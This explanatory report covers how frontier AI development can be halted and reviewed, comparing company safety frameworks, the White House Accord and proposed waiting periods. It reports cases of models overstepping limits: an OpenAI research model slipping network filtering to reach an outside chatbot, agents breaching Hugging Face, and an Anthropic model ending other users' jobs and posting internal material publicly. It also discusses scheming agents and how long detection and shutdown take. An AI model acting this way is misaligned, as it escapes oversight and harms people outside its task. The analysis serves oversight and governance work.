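# Keeping AI development stoppable and reviewable

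## What it means to be able to stop, refuse and review an AI programme

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, and each model takes months of work in several stages. An AI development programme is stoppable when identified people can halt its training, its use inside the company and its release, and can refuse a step before its effects become irreversible. It is reviewable when people outside the team can see enough of the work to judge whether to halt it or refuse a step. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should hold these powers and whether the powers would work.

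A stop can restrict access to a model already in use, suspend work on one in development or delay the start of a new one. How much it can still prevent depends on how far along the model is. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models already in use, according to law professor Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one stage of training, and in late September it suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In November Anthropic delayed the start of its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

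### Where each stage becomes hard to undo

Claude Mythos Preview went through most of the stages, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them in its account of the model's training and tests. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next piece of text over an enormous collection of documents, and the training program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The weights are the model, so anyone with a copy can run it. A training run is a computation that produces or changes the weights. Halting a run at this stage wastes money and computer time, but the unfinished model has done nothing in the world, and the company can go back to a saved copy or delete it. Anthropic's November delay falls even earlier, before pretraining has begun. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

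Post-training follows, and reinforcement learning is a large part of it. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Attempting a task can mean running code on a connected computer, so a model can now affect things outside the training run. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model working on a research question in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. Halting training stops such behaviour, but it doesn't recall messages already sent or undo the changes training has made to the weights. TechSpot reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a fresh run.

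The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), frontier companies use their most advanced models this way for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the System Card came out. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in that internal use. When a researcher asked one early version to end a single test job, it ended similar jobs belonging to every user. Another posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Staff can restart a test job and delete a public post, but they cannot know who copied the post before they deleted it.

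In April Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access to Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity and kept it off general sale. A developer that runs the model itself can cut off partners' access, though they keep what they have already learned or built. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview more widely, but it did release a later model in two configurations. Mythos 5 was for trusted partners, while Fable 5 was for general use and had added safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 became public on 9 June. The Commerce Department's order arrived three days later, and Anthropic withdrew both configurations from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. A company can therefore reverse even a public release, but the disruption grows with the number of people who rely on the product.

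Some developers publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall a model after that, and users can get round its built-in safeguards by training it a little more, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. Theft of the weights would leave the developer in much the same position. An order to the developer can still prevent the next model, but it cannot stop other people from using the copies they already have.

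### Three goals that need one another

Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to halt a training run, an internal use, a release or a running system. Refusal before impact is a decision not to take a step, made while people can still prevent its effects. Reviewable progress is development that the company records and discloses well enough for people outside the team to judge what changed and how risky the change is.

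The power to stop an AI agent tends to be used too late when it is the only safeguard. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a plan to take down an agent once its overseers confirm that it is scheming, which means covertly working against them. It objects that the agent's code may reach a product before overseers can detect the scheming and take the agent down. It therefore proposes relying mainly on refusal, so that nothing the agent writes goes anywhere important until it has passed review. Stopping the agent helps deal with whatever slips through, as does a quarantine in which staff trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, pull it from every build and hold it for rechecking.

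The power to block a model is only as useful as the evidence reviewers have about it. Before using Mythos Preview widely inside the company, Anthropic held the model back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen kinds of test in parallel. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the block. The most concerning behaviours came to light only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic said this was because the tests did not press the model hard enough in very long working sessions, many of the worst behaviours were rare, and the short window drew attention to blatant failures. Leadership could have refused to release the model internally, but it had little evidence on which to decide, so Anthropic had to rely on later monitoring and the ability to retrain the model to make up for that.

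OpenAI's experience in July 2026 points to the need for review. The company controlled its own machines and could have halted any run. Yet it had seen warning signs weeks before its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI published its technical report in late August, too late for outsiders to act on the signs, though they could still learn from them.

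Outsiders usually have little view of how a company uses its AI systems internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that users and journalists notice problems with public products, and companies often respond, but internal use produces no such signals. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for reports on the risks of internal use. The contents of these reports are less settled. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes specific items because policymakers still lack the visibility to measure or govern the risks. Even with such disclosure, reviewers can only describe what is happening unless they have the power to stop or refuse it, or can reach someone who does.

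### Perez's four questions

Perez treats a stop as an institution as well as a device, whereas the term "kill switch" suggests that the difficulty lies in building the device. He asks what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies the interruption, and whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence is good enough. These questions get harder to answer as the technology gets more complicated. Perez compares railways as well as the cases below, and tests his scheme on about 1,400 AI incidents and forty governance instruments.

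| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can technically be interrupted? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in stages; an abrupt stop is itself dangerous | Parts of the system; halting one may leave others running, and the system may act around the halt |
| Who may interrupt it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators, courts | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part; nobody for the whole |
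| What evidence justifies it? | A hazard in plain sight | Thresholds that standards and licences set in advance | Mostly the company's own judgement, on evidence the system could corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and officials' | Developer's, deployer's and user's, with no legal means of combining them |

The June withdrawal shows why the questions need separate answers. Anthropic had the technical means to cut access, but the company and the government disagreed about who should hold that power, whether a demonstrated way round the safeguards justified using it, and who had the final say on the model's safety. Perez also imagines the reverse case, in which the danger is obvious but the only person who can see it has no way to act. An AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system.

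A trigger is evidence that justifies or requires a stop, and a company can set its triggers in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI judged an unreleased model called Astra to have reached that level. But OpenAI both set the threshold and decided whether its own model had reached it. Proposals for a legal kill switch also leave gaps. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

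Perez's last column describes deployed agents running on many companies' computers. The first two questions are easier to answer for a training run inside one company, because one organisation owns the process and can decide who may end it. The questions about evidence and knowledge are just as hard in both cases.

### The timing condition

A stop also has to be fast enough. Counting from the moment the dangerous behaviour begins:

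time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time to irreversible effect

In a hypothetical case, an agent starts sending confidential files to an outside server, and the transfer will take 120 minutes. Monitoring software needs 40 minutes to detect it, managers need 30 to decide, and engineers need 20 to shut the agent down. The agent stops after 90 minutes, half an hour before the transfer would finish. If detection took 80 minutes and the other steps took the same time as before, the agent would stop after 130 minutes, ten minutes after the last file had left.

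In the real case of 20 September, most of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert. TechSpot reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and the acknowledgement three minutes later. An automatic shutdown then failed, and another two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand, close to 170 minutes in all. Some of that time may have gone into deciding whether to stop, since acknowledging an alert doesn't necessarily include that decision. Even a perfect shutdown might have come too late for one effect, because nobody can recall a query once it has reached an outside chatbot.

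The condition is stricter than it looks for two reasons. First, the stop is complete only when the system reaches a safe state, in which neither it nor the work it had begun can do further harm. A halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent. Second, the time to irreversible effect is usually a guess, so a careful developer would use slow estimates on the left of the inequality and a fast estimate of that time on the right.

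Some steps leave practically no time to detect, decide and act. Publishing weights is the clearest example, and the only way to control it is to refuse beforehand. A waiting period, a fixed time during which a new model may not help build more capable ones, gives people time to examine the model before that use begins. Lotz reports that Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that "advances the frontier". This is much longer than the 24 hours Mythos Preview got, but it covers only research aimed at making future models more capable.

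### Formal and meaningful power

An organisation can give someone the job of stopping an AI system without making them able to stop it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who spent as little as twenty seconds approving an AI targeting system's outputs, mainly confirming a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified its targets. Although a human was present at every decision, the system's answer stood in practice.

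A formal power becomes meaningful when the person who uses it has information, independence, technical means and protection. The people who gave the twenty-second approvals lacked information, and those handling the September shutdown lacked the technical means for two and a half hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation may also lack means because, although it keeps the authority to shut a system down, it has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The paper adds that people can stay in control without approving every action, provided that limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed procedures let them constrain the system when conditions change.

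Independence is harder to arrange inside a company that pays for every week of delay. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). That judgement is the company's own, and it may be right, but outsiders have little to check it against.

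Oil refineries offer a precedent for such protection. US federal law lets workers refuse a task that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but it leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Perez notes that California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Refineries in the state must now give any employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

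*Human-controllable AI* (2025) would add accountability, so that someone answers for the decision. This seems right only if the other conditions hold. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person who is blamed for an automated system they cannot control.

People disagree about who should hold these powers. Some want developers to set binding limits on themselves, and others want development to pause at fixed points whatever the developer thinks. A third group wants a public authority that can order a stop, and a fourth thinks governments need the means to halt AI development worldwide. A fifth group opposes all four proposals, arguing that strong stop powers would do more harm than good. Much of the disagreement is about whether people who can stop a system use that power, whether a stop takes effect once someone orders it, and whether reviewers can see enough early enough.

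## The view that developers should bind themselves

Supporters of self-imposed limits want the developer to have the authority to stop its own work, and to use it under rules published in advance. A developer has the training records, the test results and the unfinished model, so it can learn of a dangerous ability weeks or months before outsiders know the model exists. It can also act within hours. Anthropic's research leadership held Claude Mythos Preview back for a day and then lifted the block, without needing anyone's permission for either decision.

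A company can also change its rules quickly when the evidence changes. In September 2023, when Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, language models were little more than chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced the policy's third version. The company has revised the policy eight times, more often than most legislatures could have amended a law in that period.

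In the United States, a company's own policy may be the only rule written specifically for stopping AI systems. Congress has created no federal regime for doing so, and Perez finds that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no one the power to interrupt a system.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on what its builders and the societies around them decide to do, including whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He now wants legislation as well as voluntary restraint.

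### How a conditional commitment works

Companies usually write their limits as conditional commitments, which require the company to take a certain precaution if a model can do a certain thing. The company first describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

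Staff then evaluate each new model against the threshold. If the model has crossed it, or they cannot rule that out, the company must have a matching safeguard in place. For this threshold Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, together with tighter security around the weights. If the safeguard isn't ready, the company delays the release, or halts training where training itself creates the danger. The rule comes down to one condition:

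proceed only if the model is below the threshold, or the safeguards meet the standard for it

A developer that wants to launch can satisfy the condition by building better safeguards. Anthropic wanted the policy to make safety work a requirement for launching, so that a growing company would give that work priority.

Anthropic used this design in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments to the same design, alongside ten countries and the EU. The companies agreed to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below them. Sloan (2024) pointed out in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* that the agreement had no legal force, specified no thresholds and did not cover competitors that had not taken part.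 The participants expected to define the thresholds by the next summit, in France, but in practice each company wrote its own.

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons had its first serious test in May 2025. The company could not be certain that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. This is good evidence for self-imposed limits, since Anthropic chose the cautious option without a regulator forcing it to. But the company reports that the safeguards imposed a reasonable burden, so the case provides little evidence about what a developer would do if keeping its promise meant stopping for a year.

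A threshold can only trigger a stop if someone can tell when a model has reached it, and this evaluation turned out to be the weak step. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

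### What Anthropic used to promise, and what it promises now

In the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did. Anthropic ended it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now lists the measures it plans to take whatever happens, and separately recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

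The company gave three reasons. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered. Governments had moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the safeguards the old policy envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

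An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to stop. It covers three situations, and Anthropic commits to delay in two of them. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
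| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Overall risk reduction at least as good as theirs, and delay until it achieves this |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

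Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a careless rival is three months behind. Anthropic isn't safely ahead, and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither promise of delay applies. People who worry about a race usually have this situation in mind. Anthropic may still pause, and since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it has not promised to.

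The phrase "highly capable" narrows the promises further. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. That requires either that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, with automated research plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling is a demanding standard. If more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

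In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that crossing the threshold by the second route requires progress as a whole to speed up. If AI tools were doing much of the work, but progress kept its old pace because other sources of progress were drying up, Anthropic would not count that. It reasons that a steady trend may well continue, whereas the threshold exists to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. The definition is defensible, but it would let a company rely very heavily on AI to do its research before either promise of delay took effect.

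Anthropic tightened other parts of the policy. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states its conclusions as likelihoods. It concludes, for example, that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without the company noticing is "very unlikely", and it includes Claude's own review of the assessment. The company must also get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Since July it has had to disclose that it has made a redaction, but in the same revision it stopped giving every ordinary employee the full report. At least 200 employees now receive the full report, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information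 had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

The policy also relies on public goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding, by January 2027, more ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal in October, after building an automated system and comparing its results with several months of outside findings. A company can therefore do difficult work to meet a non-binding goal, but this example doesn't show that it would hold back a product to meet one.

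### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a plainer promise to halt. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, and it promised to halt further development until it had. This commitment applied in 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

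The commitment takes effect when a model reaches a given level of ability, whatever rivals are doing. However, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI added this clause in 2025. That year it also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's categories of severe risk and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users.

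Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", with an alert threshold below each one to give staff time to prepare. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from March 2025, when Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place. An early alert helps with the timing problem because the company can start deciding before the danger arrives.

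In September 2025 Google added a critical level for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews, which had applied to public launches, to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. Like Anthropic, Google has tied its conduct to that of its rivals. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, it warned that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers offered similar protection, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

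All three companies therefore account for competitors in their frameworks, but in different ways. OpenAI accepts a duty to halt but allows itself an exception if a rival behaves badly. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or behaving well. A developer with poor information about its rivals would still have a duty to halt under OpenAI's approach, but would usually be free to continue under Anthropic's.

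### Who inside the company may order a stop

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval to each Risk Report and decide on any development or release that follows from it. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that appoints some of the directors. Neither the board nor the trust ordinarily has to agree beforehand.

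The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create, so either can block the decision. This is a sensible place to require a second approval, because a company under pressure from rivals would find that argument the most tempting. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval when choosing the reviewers.

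Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an awkward combination of jobs. The officer approves development and release decisions, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, and receives reports that the company has broken it. As some protection, staff can report anonymously or go to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer must also reach a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

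OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the decision-maker may reject. The board can reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, internal governance councils approve response plans and judge whether a model's safety case is good enough.

OpenAI also has a committee with a more formal power to stop a release. When the company reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, it gave undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the non-profit foundation that controls it. Under these undertakings, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's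 board but can observe its meetings. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Of the three companies' arrangements, this one comes closest to an independent internal stop. State officials negotiated it, so OpenAI cannot drop it as easily as it could rewrite a policy. However, the wording is about releases and does not expressly give the committee power to halt training runs or internal use, the stages at which OpenAI's models caused trouble in 2026. The committee can demand other safety measures, and that power might extend to those stages if its members pushed for it.

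### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia all signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

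1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they have found.

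The accord would make the companies' internal arrangements more alike. It applies during training as well as after release, and it provides for an outside check of the controls at companies that might otherwise have avoided one. Auditors would also report directly to the board committee. But the four layers are for finding and fixing problems, and none of them identifies a person who may halt a training run or specifies what should happen if a problem can't be fixed. On that point the accord is weaker than what the companies promised in Seoul two years earlier.

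Trump's AI pact creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, though under the text the measures could later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor can report that a control works as the company designed it even if the control is too weak for the danger.

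### The firm as judge of its own trigger

Newman and colleagues make the same complaint about company frameworks in general. They welcome Google's openness about Gemini 2.5 Pro but find it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. Food and drug makers aren't the sole judges of their products' safety, and Newman and colleagues see no reason to treat AI differently. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, with a margin of safety to allow for uncertain measurements.

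Anthropic's record shows how hard it is for outsiders to assess a company that judges its own compliance. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the policy's first year. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That may well be true, and a company with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer a three-day delay. But the company that missed the deadline also decided how much the lapse mattered and set the new deadline.

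A change in May 2025 raises a similar doubt. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would apply to the model, so that the company no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many users bypassing the safeguards, and that very few employees could steal a model anyway. An independent body might have accepted this argument, but the change didn't need independent approval, and Anthropic benefited from it almost at once.

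Developers also rely more on judgement as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk. This was a responsible way to handle the doubt, but it left more of the decision to the discretion of employees of a company with a product to sell. The commercial stakes have grown since. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, Anthropic activated part of its policy in November while preparing to sell shares to the public.

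The developers' main reply is that their rivals might not stop. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it rewrote the policy, but it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. It also says it would rather make difficult but achievable commitments than retain ones it might be unable to honour.

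The argument has some force, because a lone halt does not reduce the danger from anyone else's model. But every company in a race can make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Conditional promises are supposed to solve this by having each developer agree to be careful if the others are. For that to work, the companies need to see what their rivals are doing, but Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which of its three situations applies, and it would then use its best judgement. Anthropic could therefore be released from a promise to delay because a rival was secretive.

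Competition also doesn't explain why a company should decide for itself whether its trigger has been met. An outside body could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and still take account of what rivals were doing. Developers can answer that outsiders know less and act more slowly. This is often true today, though embedding evaluators in the company would narrow the gap. A company can also hold back without an outside ruling, as Anthropic did with the six-week delay that Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, but it can end such a delay on its own judgement too.

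Laws in California, New York and the EU now build on the company frameworks by requiring frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts this as a success of its original policy. It addresses these requirements partly through a separate compliance framework, and still describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, including its promises to delay, as voluntary. Anthropic thinks that in the longer run, third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

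## The view that development should pause at fixed points

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all promised to hold models back in some circumstances, but those promises depend largely on each company's own test results. Supporters of scheduled pauses want some delays to happen regardless of the results. They argue that if AI does more and more of the work of building its successor, the gap between one model and the next may become too short for people to understand what changed, so time for review has to be set aside in advance.

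Suppose a company takes six months to build a model, and its staff need two months to work out how the model differs from the last one. They finish well before the next model is ready. Then a new model helps so much that its successor takes only a month to build. The successor is ready before staff have finished studying the model that helped build it, and it may have inherited faults they haven't found. They could hand some of the review to the new model, but then they would be relying on the system they are supposed to be checking.

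AI already does part of this work. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay that describes a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds another, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and thinks AI may be capable of it in the near future.

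METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). In a narrower test described by the blog Noahpinion, Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the humans. Neither finding shows when full automation might happen, but review could fall behind well before then.

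### From an option to pause to a draft law

Anthropic made an early version of the argument in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. The company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" while society and alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, caught up. Scientific American reported that the company suggested a global coordination mechanism loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but found the proposal short on specifics. The leading developers would all have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. They would also need to agree beforehand on what requires them to stop and what allows them to restart, because once a pause begins, whoever is losing most from it has a reason to dispute the terms.

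Some readers doubted Anthropic's motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American he didn't think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), pointed out that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. A company with a selfish reason for wanting a pause may still be right that one is needed, but the suspicion is a good reason not to let any one developer choose when everyone stops.

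On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to agree on than when to use them.

Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

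Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Today's models give researchers plenty to study. He argues that if slowing down gave alignment researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that companies halt training.

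Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and Elon Musk agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the warning about a commercial race but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company that was winning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argued that pacing was popular but no one knew what it meant or how to carry it out, so supporters could promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

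On 30 November, twelve days after Leicht's essay appeared, Amodei published his second essay, which outlines a law in five parts. The first three would give people outside a company more information about its models, through risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's). The other two, a waiting period and a set of capability checkpoints, would slow development directly. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His waiting period therefore restricts what a developer may do with a new model but lets other work continue.

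### What a waiting period forbids

The proposed law would bar a developer, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Anthropic's 14-day experiment applies much the same restriction. Parekh notes that safety and security staff can still use the new model during that time.

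annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule that would forbid all internal use except safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those involving swarms of agents or very long tasks. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. In an emergency the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, subject to confirmation by a higher body.

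California legislators are considering a waiting period too. On 7 December state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that its "deployment lag" would make the largest developers wait before using a new frontier model to automate frontier research, or using anything it generated to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. In the meantime, they could still train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

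| Version | Length | When the clock starts | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | After training | Research aimed at making future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training, as Gould and Bostock describe it below | Using the model to improve future frontier models' capabilities |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | When the developer files a fingerprint of the weights with an auditor | All internal use except safety testing |
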